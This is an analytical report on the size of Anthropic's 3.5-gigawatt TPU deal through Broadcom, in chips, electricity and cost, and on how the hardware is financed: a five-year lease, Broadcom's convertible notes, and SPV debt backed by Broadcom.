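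Google is also large enough to negotiate directly with memory makers and factories, as its reported booking with Intel suggests. Its TPU orders now place it steadily among the three largest customers, according to supply-chain sources in DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026). Google can also buy complete systems from Nvidia, which Google Cloud rents out alongside TPUs, but it would have to pay for a competitor's chips and adapt software to them.

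Google would find it harder to do all of Broadcom's work itself. Its Axion processor shows that it can manage a complex chip project, but Axion builds on Arm's designs and doesn't have to exchange data with thousands of other chips at a TPU's speed. Google would need to hire SerDes specialists or license the circuits, and reserve its own manufacturing. Licensing is more realistic, and if Peddie is right about Ironwood, Google already does this for one part. So far it has mostly moved work to other suppliers, which lowers the price without requiring a large new engineering organisation.

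Tan also attributed Broadcom's security to more than the contract. In June he told analysts that Broadcom's "vastly superior technology and execution" compared with the alternatives would keep the Google business growing, according to VectorShift. His explanation is reasonable, because the agreement guarantees Broadcom a large amount of work, but most likely concentrated in the next few years. After that, Broadcom will have to keep delivering better chips than MediaTek or delivering them sooner.

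## What 3.5 gigawatts amounts to in chips, power and money

Outsiders have to estimate the size of Anthropic's deal from the 3.5 gigawatts alone. The figure probably corresponds to between two million and just over three million TPUs, about as much electricity as Ireland uses, and some $120 billion of hardware. These estimates depend first on what the gigawatts measure.

### What the gigawatts measure

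Broadcom did not say in its filing what the 3.5 gigawatts covers. The figure could include only the power used by the TPUs. It could be the critical IT load, which is the power a building can deliver to all its computing equipment, including host processors and network switches. Or it could cover the whole site, including cooling and electricity lost in transformers and backup systems.

The 3.5 gigawatts most likely refers to critical IT load. Data-centre owners usually lease out space by this measure, and it covers the chips and network parts that Broadcom sells. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, also uses it for five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic, which total 1.43 gigawatts.

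Cooling and electrical losses typically add 10 to 30% to the power used by the computers in a modern data centre. If Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts covers only the computers, the sites will need about 3.9 to 4.6 gigawatts from the grid or their own power plants. If it covers the whole site, 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts will reach the computers.

### Electricity

Equipment that draws 3.5 gigawatts all year uses about 30.7 terawatt-hours of electricity (3.5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). Ireland used about 32 terawatt-hours in total in 2024. The United States uses somewhat more than 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so Anthropic's new capacity would add about 0.7% to national demand if all of it were there. At TechInformed's ratio of 770,000 homes per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts equals the consumption of about 2.7 million US homes.

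Actual consumption will differ because cooling adds to the total and computers rarely run at full power all the time. If cooling and losses add 20% and the equipment averages 80% of its maximum power, the total is 29.4 terawatt-hours, almost the same as the simple calculation. Consumption will reach this level only when all the chips are running, which could be well after 2027.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US industry pays, 30.7 terawatt-hours a year costs about $2.5 billion. Over five years that comes to $12 billion, about a tenth of the estimated price of the hardware.

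### Chips

The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the equipment around it. When Google introduced Ironwood in 2025, it said a full pod of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1,085 watts per chip. If that figure covers the computing equipment but not the cooling plant, the whole site needs about 1,190 to 1,410 watts per chip.

The 3.5 gigawatts would power 3.2 million Ironwood chips at 1,085 watts per chip, or 2.5 million at 1,410 watts. The lower number applies if Broadcom is counting the whole site's power and the cooling is inefficient.

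The October 2025 agreement provides a check, since Google and Anthropic announced up to one million TPUs together with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity. A million chips at 1,085 watts each need 1.09 gigawatts of IT load, or about 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts for the whole site. Both figures fit, although the whole-site figure fits "well over" slightly better. The check is loose because one million was only the announced maximum, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic's commitment as more than a million.

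Anthropic will probably not receive Ironwood chips under the new deal. Broadcom plans to supply the 8i in 2027, and Google has not published that chip's power consumption. If an 8i and its surrounding equipment draw 30% more than an Ironwood chip, which is only a guess, 3.5 gigawatts could power 1.9 to 2.5 million 8i chips.

A chip count is also a poor measure of computing power, so analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI converts them by comparing their maximum speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops and an Ironwood chip 4.6, so one Ironwood chip counts as 2.3 H100s. On this measure, 3.5 gigawatts of Ironwood chips would equal 5.8 to 7.5 million H100s.

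The conversion to H100-equivalents ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when a model is answering requests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the industry's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. The conversion therefore probably understates what Anthropic will get from the 8i, which has larger and faster memory.

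### How long Broadcom would take to make them

Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000. The total computing power of the shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Broadcom was also shipping more powerful chips. This growth was unusually fast. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

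Broadcom does not publish chip shipments, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Its *Methodology* starts with Broadcom's AI sales, keeps the 65 to 70% that comes from custom accelerators, estimates how much of this is for TPUs, and divides the result by a price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that price by adding up the likely costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and assuming that Broadcom earns a gross margin of around 60%.

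Epoch AI's model estimates Ironwood's manufacturing cost at $4,600 to $5,500 and its price at $9,800 to $14,700, with a middle price estimate of $12,000. The price covers the chip module but not the network. Epoch AI runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the middle result with a 90% range.

Uncertainty about the price alone leaves a lot of room for error in the chip count. Revenue of $9.6 billion would correspond to 800,000 chips at $12,000 each, about 650,000 at $14,700, or 980,000 at $9,800. One semiconductor research firm put the price at only $8,000, which would mean 1.2 million chips.

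Broadcom does not disclose how its sales divide among customers or TPU generations either, so Epoch AI relies partly on conversations with experts to estimate the split. Its estimate may also be wrong about memory, which it counts among Broadcom's costs although Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. If Broadcom does not supply even the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, its price per chip is lower than Epoch AI assumes and the number of chips is higher.

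If Broadcom makes 800,000 chips a quarter, it would need three to four quarters to produce 3.5 gigawatts of Ironwood chips, or about two and a half to three quarters with the higher-power 8i assumed above. Both estimates assume that Anthropic gets every TPU Broadcom makes, but Google needs most of them for itself and its cloud customers. If Anthropic got a third of the output and production stayed level, the deliveries would take two to three years.

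TPU production is likely to grow. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* forecasts about 4 million TPUs in 2026, 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports a much higher target. If Peddie's 2027 forecast is right, delivering 3.5 gigawatts of Ironwood chips that year would take half to two-thirds of all TPUs produced. Delivery over two years or more is more plausible, unless output grows much faster than Peddie expects.

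Chips can also ship long before customers start using them. Tan said in September that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but that he had to consider whether customers would deploy them on time, CRN reported.

### Money

The best guide to the price is a financing from earlier in 2026, in which outside investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would cost $120.75 billion. This is probably a little high, because the debt pays for more than a gigawatt. If it pays for 1.1 gigawatts, the price falls to $31.4 billion per gigawatt and the total to $110 billion.

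The data centres cost extra. The developers of the five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and some have also put in their own money. Adding that debt to the cost of the hardware gives about $45 billion per gigawatt, or $158 billion for 3.5 gigawatts. This is within the usual range of estimates, which heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* gives as $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, most of it for hardware.

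The price per chip is harder to reconcile with earlier estimates. A gigawatt of IT load can power about 920,000 Ironwood chips, so $34.5 billion works out to about $37,000 per chip, including its share of the rack and network. Patel and colleagues had estimated $25,000 in late 2025. The memory shortage may explain part of the increase. The debt may also cover fees and other costs besides the racks, or some racks may hold newer, more expensive chips. At the 2025 price, 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $81 billion, but the later financing suggests that this estimate is too low.

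In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged a second, larger financing. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes it as part of the capacity agreement Broadcom had already announced, with deliveries starting in 2027. The companies gave no figure in gigawatts. At the price of the first financing, $63 billion would buy 1.8 gigawatts, about half of the 3.5. The rest would cost nearly $58 billion at the same price.

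The estimate of $120.75 billion measures something different from the $125.2 billion that, as Dina reported, Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPUs, though the two figures are very close.

A lease payment has to cover interest as well as hardware. Suppose the owner of the racks borrows their full price at 6%, roughly the average rate on the $34.5 billion, and repays it in equal monthly instalments over five years. The payments would total 1.16 times the price, so $125.2 billion of rent would pay for about $108 billion of hardware, or 3.1 gigawatts. If the racks still have value after five years, the owner could charge less and the same rent would cover more hardware.

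The lease may also cover a different set of racks. The two financings' debt of $34.5 billion and $63 billion totals $97.5 billion, or about $113 billion with interest. The lease could consist mainly of the hardware they fund, about 2.8 gigawatts, some of which Anthropic began to receive in 2026. The lease is too small to cover both the first gigawatt and all 3.5 gigawatts of later capacity, since rent on 4.5 gigawatts at this price would be about $180 billion.

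Finally, racks of 8i chips may not cost the same per gigawatt as the racks in the first financing. The 8i's larger memory raises the cost, but the chip may also draw more power, which would spread the cost over more watts. For these reasons, the lease supports an estimate of somewhat more than $100 billion for the hardware, but it does not confirm the 3.5 gigawatts.

### How the capacity figures fit together

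News reports have given Anthropic's TPU capacity as 1, 3.5 and 5 gigawatts, and some of these figures overlap. The first gigawatt or so is due in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the 3.5 gigawatts are additional, which would bring the total to about 4.5 gigawatts.

Different sources use the figure of 5 gigawatts for different things. In April, heise online cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's total computing capacity would rise to 5 gigawatts in the coming years. This could be the sum of the two TPU deals, since the first was for "well over" a gigawatt. But in June, in Broadcom's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Tan mentioned 5 gigawatts on top of the capacity for 2026, which would bring the total to more than 6.

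Two other accounts support Tan's version. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes 5 gigawatts of new TPU capacity to Google and Broadcom together. Hashrate Index, which covers the computing industry, describes the April deal as up to 5 gigawatts from the two companies. The filing describes the 3.5 gigawatts as only part of Anthropic's commitment, so the April total was most likely about 5 gigawatts, with the other 1.5 coming from Google Cloud. Tan could fairly say that Broadcom was enabling all of it, because Broadcom also makes Google's TPUs. Anthropic did not confirm this split in its announcement.

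| Capacity | When | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 GW | From 2026 | TPUs under the 2025 agreements |
| About 3.5 GW | From 2027 | New TPU capacity through Broadcom |
| 5 GW | From 2027 | All new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, including the 3.5 GW |
| Up to 5 GW | Not stated | A separate agreement with Amazon, for other chips |
| Over 20 GW | Through 2028 | A financing target for several AI developers |

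Part of the capacity that Broadcom associated with 2026 may arrive at the same time as the first of the 3.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected lenders to pay out about $24 billion of the first $34.5 billion by summer 2027. If the payments follow deliveries, about 30% of the systems they finance will arrive after that.

Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone aim to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the hardware alone would cost about $690 billion. The three companies have not said how much of the computing would go to Anthropic, and their target does not oblige Anthropic to take any of it.

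Anthropic is planning for more TPUs after the April deal. Its share prospectus includes an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing from 2028 to 2031, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). This estimate is separate from the $125.2 billion lease, and Anthropic left it out of its table of commitments.

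The sum could pay for 3.1 to 3.7 gigawatts if Anthropic leases only the hardware, on the same terms as above. If it rents finished capacity from a cloud provider, the addition would fall to about 2 gigawatts, based on Patel and colleagues' estimate of $70,000 per rented chip, which implies about $65 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

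## How Anthropic leases the chips and what Broadcom will lend it

Under the April deal with Broadcom, an Anthropic subsidiary leases the TPUs for five years and pays a fee each quarter. The total commitment is $125.2 billion. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes, which are written promises to pay later with interest, for up to $42 billion of this rent. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

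The terms became public with Anthropic's share offering. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL from 1 October 2026, gave the main figures. Anthropic filed its Form S-1 publicly on 26 October with 33 exhibits, including a chip lease and the note agreement. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price of a pod of chips. US rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial.

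### Who owns the chips

Anthropic leases the racks of chips from companies that investors set up to own them. In the first financing, a company called AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom announced in October that a second new company will do the same with the equipment in the $63 billion financing.

The original lease was probably between Broadcom and Anthropic. In its June quarterly report, Broadcom wrote that it had arranged for "an investor partner" to take on certain agreements to buy AI racks, along with the related leases to a customer. An investor can only take on a lease that already exists, so Anthropic had apparently signed before Broadcom found someone to own the racks. This fits the April filing, in which Broadcom was still talking to financial partners.

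The unnamed customer is almost certainly Anthropic. The newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Broadcom named Anthropic when describing the computing capacity but wrote "a customer" when describing the financing.

Because Anthropic leases its chips, it has very little capital spending. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, Global Data Center Hub reported, less than 0.4% of what it has committed to this one lease.

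### When the lease starts and ends

By 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases of all kinds that had not yet started. An equipment lease normally starts when the owner makes the equipment available, so that total probably included most of the $125.2 billion.

Each batch of racks probably has its own five-year lease. Broadcom's June report refers to "5-year terms" in the plural, and Broadcom's guarantee to the investors grows as more racks go into service. Leases on racks that go into service in January 2027 would end in January 2032, and leases on racks that start a year later would end in 2033. Anthropic's payments would start small, rise as deliveries continue, and taper off at the end.

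The rent would average about $6.3 billion a quarter over 20 quarters, or $25 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Rijo's publication, PPC Land. Six months of rent at the average rate would have taken about three-quarters of that revenue, before Anthropic paid for buildings, electricity, staff or any other chips. Anthropic can afford the lease only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which helps explain why Broadcom wrote in April that the deal depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

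Anthropic's rent is supposed to repay the lenders in full, with interest, over the five years. If it does, the owner will hold the racks free of debt when the lease ends. It could then lease them to Anthropic again at a lower rent, lease them to someone else or sell them. Anthropic would own the racks only if it bought them, either through an option in its contract or by negotiating a purchase at that point.

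The racks' value by then is hard to predict. An 8i chip will be several generations old in 2032, and newer chips will do more work with the same electricity. But if computing is still as scarce as it is now, people will keep using old chips. The short lease leaves most of this risk with the owner and its backers. It also lets Anthropic replace the chips while keeping the power supply, since some of its power contracts run for 20 years.

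### Whether the lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts

The lease probably covers most of the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing. Anthropic leases the equipment in the $63 billion financing, which is part of the April deal, and the rent is enough for roughly 3.1 gigawatts. If the lease also includes racks that arrived in 2026, it covers less of the new capacity. Nobody outside the companies can check this properly without the price per pod.

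The lease is too small to cover all the TPU capacity Anthropic has agreed to take from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic (2026) put that agreement at five gigawatts when it announced a funding round in May, so Tan did not misspeak when he gave the same number in June. Rent on five gigawatts at the lease's prices would be about $200 billion. Anthropic must be getting the rest of the capacity under other contracts, probably mostly with Google Cloud.

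Broadcom's plans for Anthropic have grown since then. On its September earnings call, Broadcom said it expected Anthropic to deploy 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips in 2026, 5 gigawatts of 8i chips in 2027 and a further 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*. Rent on the 10 gigawatts would be about $400 billion, more than the total for all the leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started as of June. Unless Anthropic has signed very large contracts since, most of the 2028 figure is a forecast.

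### How the notes replace rent

The Note Purchase Agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom took effect on 31 March 2026. It lets Anthropic issue notes to Broadcom only to cover the quarterly fees that Anthropic's subsidiary owes under the equipment lease. Anthropic receives no cash for these notes, unlike a typical borrower, which can spend the proceeds as it likes. For example, if the subsidiary owes $6 billion in a quarter, Anthropic might pay $4 billion in cash and issue a $2 billion note for the rest.

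Anthropic cannot use the notes to pay for salaries, electricity or another supplier's chips, so all of Broadcom's credit supports demand for hardware that Broadcom helped to make. Anthropic's subsidiary owes the rent but the parent company issues the notes, so the notes also move debt from the subsidiary to the parent. This matters little if the parent has guaranteed the rent.

The full $42 billion would cover about a third of the lease, or nearly seven quarters of average rent. Since the rent will start below average, the money could last longer. The notes would be most useful in 2027 and 2028, when Anthropic will have to pay for new racks before it has earned much from them.

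The companies that own the racks have to repay their own lenders in cash, so an Anthropic note would not help them. When Anthropic issues a note for racks that an investor company owns, Broadcom presumably has to pay the rent in cash and keep the note. Broadcom would then spend cash even though Anthropic never receives any.

Broadcom could not easily lend the whole $42 billion at once. It had $19.6 billion in cash on 3 May, and its operations generated $10.5 billion in the quarter that ended that day. It could make the loans over two or three years, but that would leave less money for dividends, new factories and payments to suppliers. This may be why the agreement lets Broadcom name a financing partner, who would presumably buy some or all of the notes instead.

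Broadcom's shareholders would have had trouble finding this $42 billion commitment. In its June report, Broadcom listed its purchase commitments and $4.1 billion of other contractual commitments, mostly for IT and similar services. Neither total includes the $42 billion. Broadcom may not have had to include it, because the company will owe nothing unless Anthropic issues notes.

Anthropic also had to provide security. In April 2026 it put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances, according to KSL. As with a tenant's deposit, the money is still Anthropic's, but Anthropic cannot spend it, and Broadcom can presumably take it if Anthropic does not pay. The deposit tied up cash months before the first of the 2027 capacity was due, and it means the notes help Anthropic's cash position by less than their full $42 billion.

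### What the notes would cost

Anthropic does not pay the interest on the notes in cash either. The interest is added to the debt each quarter and compounds. The annual rate is 9% for notes Anthropic issues in normal conditions and 13% for those it issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Notes already issued at 9% would apparently keep that rate during a breach.

The table shows how a $10 billion note would grow if Anthropic repaid nothing for five years. The five years are only an example, chosen to match the length of the lease.

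| Time since issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10.9 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 3 years | $13.1 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 5 years | $15.6 billion | $19.0 billion |

The five-year figure at 9% is $10 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20, since five years contain 20 quarters.

The cost of the whole facility depends on how early Anthropic uses it. If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes every quarter for five years, all at 9%, it would owe about $52 billion at the end. If it paid all its rent with notes from the start, at the average of $6.3 billion a quarter, it would reach the limit in the seventh quarter and owe about $60 billion after five years. Both calculations assume the added interest does not count towards the $42 billion limit.

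The notes are an expensive way for Anthropic to borrow. The debt in the first financing costs about 6% on average, although the racks and Broadcom's guarantee back that debt, while a noteholder depends mainly on Anthropic's own credit. Convertible notes usually carry lower interest than ordinary loans because the right to convert is valuable, but Broadcom gets both a high rate and the chance to own shares. On these terms, the notes make more sense as a reserve for Anthropic than as its normal way to pay rent.

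The notes have a serious weakness as a reserve because Anthropic cannot count on them when it would need them most. Certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease due at once, and Anthropic could then make only limited use of the notes to pay it. The 13% rate suggests that Anthropic can still issue notes after some lesser breaches.

If the notes convert, Anthropic repays the debt with new shares, and existing shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its financing agreements, so the effect can only be estimated roughly. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), $42 billion would convert into about 506 million shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites Axios for a company valuation of $1.5 trillion at that price, which implies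 roughly 18 billion shares. The new shares would equal less than 3% of that number, or about 4% if $60 billion converted.

### The share offering and the state of the notes

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before it completed its IPO. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and it closed the offering the next day (Anthropic 2026).

Demand for the shares was strong. As late as 17 November, Anthropic had expected a price between $70 and $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares sold for $83, raising $81.3 billion before the banks used their option to buy more. That was above the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The extra shares brought the total to about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6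 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Broadcom also bought shares. It and six other companies (Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and an arm of TSMC) together paid about $26.0 billion at the IPO price in a private sale. Anthropic did not say how much each company bought.

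The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as the whole TPU lease. With that much cash, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% to pay its rent. But the money also has to cover many other commitments, and it is only a little over a third of the $321.4 billion in leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started as of June. If revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the notes could still become useful in 2028 or later.

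As of early December 2026, neither company had announced a sale of notes. Broadcom reports its next results on 9 December, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, but they cover a quarter that ended before the IPO closed. Those results would include a late November sale only if Broadcom chose to mention it or listed it among events after the quarter's end. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, due in early 2027, should be a better source.

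### A supplier that is also a lender

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest", which might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It added that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could also limit how much capacity Anthropic can get. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that the two companies are in dispute, although the conflict is real.

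A bank lending to Anthropic would want it to spend carefully, but Broadcom earns a margin on each chip, so it gains when Anthropic takes more capacity. Broadcom can also lend Anthropic part of the rent at 9%. It could raise the price of future chips and offer credit to make the increase easier to accept. Anthropic can use Amazon's or Nvidia's chips for future growth, which limits how much Broadcom could raise prices, but it cannot easily leave a five-year lease.

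Broadcom also works for Anthropic's competitors. AlphaSense counts six leading AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, among Broadcom's partners for custom chips. If parts are scarce, Broadcom has to decide whose chips to finish first. If Anthropic misses payments, Broadcom may arrange a sale of the racks, and Google, which already runs its own models on TPUs, would be an obvious buyer.

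Broadcom has a reason to treat Anthropic well, since it would lose money on its Anthropic shares if the company ran short of computing power. The companies in the private sale bought Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, so Broadcom's influence over Anthropic comes from its contracts rather than its shares.

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that in March Anthropic needed far more computing power than it could pay for from its sales. Broadcom was a natural lender because it knows what the chips are worth and who else could use them. Broadcom also shares some of the risk, because if Anthropic grows slowly and pays in notes, Broadcom has to wait for its money along with Anthropic's other investors.

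Broadcom's lending was partly a response to competition from Nvidia. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using "a massive amount of its balance sheet" to support sales and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Some investors worry about how much now depends on a few firms. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co described the financing as a "concentrated bet" on whether two companies can generate enough revenue to support it.

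The notes can cover only about a third of the rent. That limits the usual objection to such deals, which is that a supplier's sales look stronger than they are when it lends its customers the money to buy. Anthropic must get the other $83 billion from its customers or from investors, which now include Broadcom.

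## How outside investors pay for the chips

Broadcom wants payment when it delivers the hardware, long before Anthropic has paid the rent on it. Outside lenders provide the money in the meantime, and arranged $97.5 billion of debt for this in June and October 2026.

### How the money moves

Each company that owns the racks is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which exists for one transaction. It has no customers besides Anthropic and no assets besides the racks and the lease. The money moves in five steps:

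1. Anthropic commits to lease a set of racks for five years.
2. The SPV borrows against that commitment from banks, insurers and private-credit funds, which make loans with their investors' money.
3. As the racks arrive, the SPV pays for them with the borrowed money, and Broadcom gets paid for its chips and networking equipment.
4. Anthropic runs the racks and pays the SPV rent every quarter.
5. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay part of the debt.

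Suppose the SPV borrows $2.2 billion for one batch of racks at 6% and repays it in 20 equal quarterly payments of about $128 million. The first payment covers $33 million of interest and reduces the debt by $95 million. The last payment includes less than $2 million of interest. After two years the SPV still owes $1.4 billion, and its racks already have to compete with newer chips. If Anthropic stopped paying then, the lenders would need to recover that amount from somewhere else.

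The arrangement lets Anthropic use the racks without first raising their full price. Broadcom makes a large sale and gets the money years earlier than if it leased out the racks itself. The lenders get regular payments at a known rate, with the racks as collateral. Banks can also earn fees by arranging the loans and selling them on.

Lenders would normally hesitate to rely on Anthropic to pay for five years, because its revenue has grown very fast but it has no long record of steady profits. Outside investors supply the cash, and Broadcom, which has a longer history and many other customers, promises to absorb some of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI describes Broadcom's part as "vendor-supported financing."

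Using a separate company makes Broadcom's promise of support easier to define, because the SPV's lenders know exactly which racks and rent they have a claim on, and Broadcom can limit what it might owe. The debt is on the SPV's books rather than Broadcom's or Anthropic's, but Anthropic still owes the rent, Broadcom still owes its promised support, and the risk that Anthropic's business will disappoint remains.

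### The June financing

Apollo (2026) announced the first financing on 9 June and rounded the deal's $34.5 billion of debt up to $35 billion. The racks, with more than 1 gigawatt of capacity, were to be installed from mid-2026 at sites run by the data-centre company Fluidstack. Apollo's funds led the lending, and Blackstone and several global banks took part.

The lenders divided the debt into three parts, called tranches, with different risks and interest rates.

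| Tranche | Amount | Annual interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

A1 and A2 are the senior debt and B is the junior debt. If the rent and the racks bring in too little to repay everyone, the B lenders take the first losses. In most companies, shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. The companies have described only debt in this deal, so the B lenders seem to have taken on much of the risk that shareholders would usually bear.

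The SPV borrows the $34.5 billion in stages. Epoch AI expected about 16 releases over a little more than a year, which would average $2.2 billion each. This protects the lenders if deliveries stop partway, because the amount they have lent stays close to the value of the racks already in place.

Broadcom signed its support agreement, called a backstop, on 8 June. Its exposure likewise rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. The maximum is $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior debt, perhaps because the debt is released in stages. If the SPV borrows equal amounts over 14 months and repays each in monthly instalments over five years, it will have repaid about a tenth of the senior debt by the last release. It would then owe its senior lenders about $27 billion, so a $29 billion limit would leave some room for unpaid interest and other costs.

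If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go to the lenders first, with A1 and A2 ahead of B. Broadcom then covers what A1 and A2 are still owed, up to its limit. The B lenders get only what the sale brings in beyond the debt to A1 and A2, plus any rent they had already received. They would probably do better if Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying the rent, but Broadcom did not promise them that.

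### What Broadcom's backstop is worth

The difference in interest rates gives a rough price for Broadcom's support. The B lenders asked for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which on $24 billion is $660 million a year. The annual saving shrinks as the SPV repays the debt, and totals about $1.8 billion over five years if the instalments are equal.

If Treasuries yield 4%, A1 costs 5%, or 3.5 points less than B. On $6 billion, that saves another $210 million in a full year, for a total saving of $870 million across the senior debt.

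Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because some of the gap reflects A2 lenders being repaid before B lenders. Even without Broadcom's backstop, A2 lenders would have had first claim on the racks, and $4.5 billion of junior debt would have absorbed losses before they did. Those lenders would therefore probably have accepted less than 8.5%.

This comparison of the two tranches is sound, but it may understate how much the backstop helped the whole deal. Investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom's support, but they would not necessarily have lent another $30 billion on similar terms. With that much more unsupported debt to sell, Apollo might have needed to offer a much higher rate, or might not have found enough buyers at any reasonable rate.

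Broadcom's backstop allowed the senior tranches to get investment-grade ratings, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). Many insurers and bond funds can buy little or no debt below that grade. So besides lowering the interest rate, the backstop brought in lenders who might otherwise have refused the loan.

Broadcom mentioned no fee when it described the backstop in its June report. The company's main reward is selling the hardware, and it also avoids financing the purchase itself, which would have taken far more cash than it had.

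### The October financing

The second financing, which the banks reportedly called Project North Star, is $63 billion, nearly twice as large as the first. Broadcom and the lenders announced it on 26 October. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt for a new SPV, and Blackstone is providing part of the junior debt.

Broadcom and the lenders did not say in their announcement how the $63 billion was split between senior and junior debt. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two people familiar with the deal. That leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt. 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese summary of reports by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, gives about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. These add up to $60 billion, so the Reuters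 figure fits the announced total of $63 billion better.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Junior share of the total | 13% | 31% |
| Limit on Broadcom's support | $29 billion | 72.5% of unpaid lease amounts, less the racks' sale value |
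| Start of deliveries | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

Some of the $63 billion may not have had a committed lender. The announcement names Blackstone as the sole provider of "the committed portion" of the junior debt, which implies that another portion was uncommitted. 董 puts Blackstone's share at $9 billion. If that figure is right, the arrangers still had to find buyers for roughly $10 billion of the riskiest debt. But Blackstone alone agreed to lend twice as much without Broadcom's support as all the B lenders together had in June.

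Broadcom disclosed its new obligation in a Form 8-K on 27 October. It used Item 2.03, which covers direct financial obligations and certain obligations that are not on a company's balance sheet, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Unlike the item Broadcom used in April, Item 2.03 is compulsory when the obligation is material.

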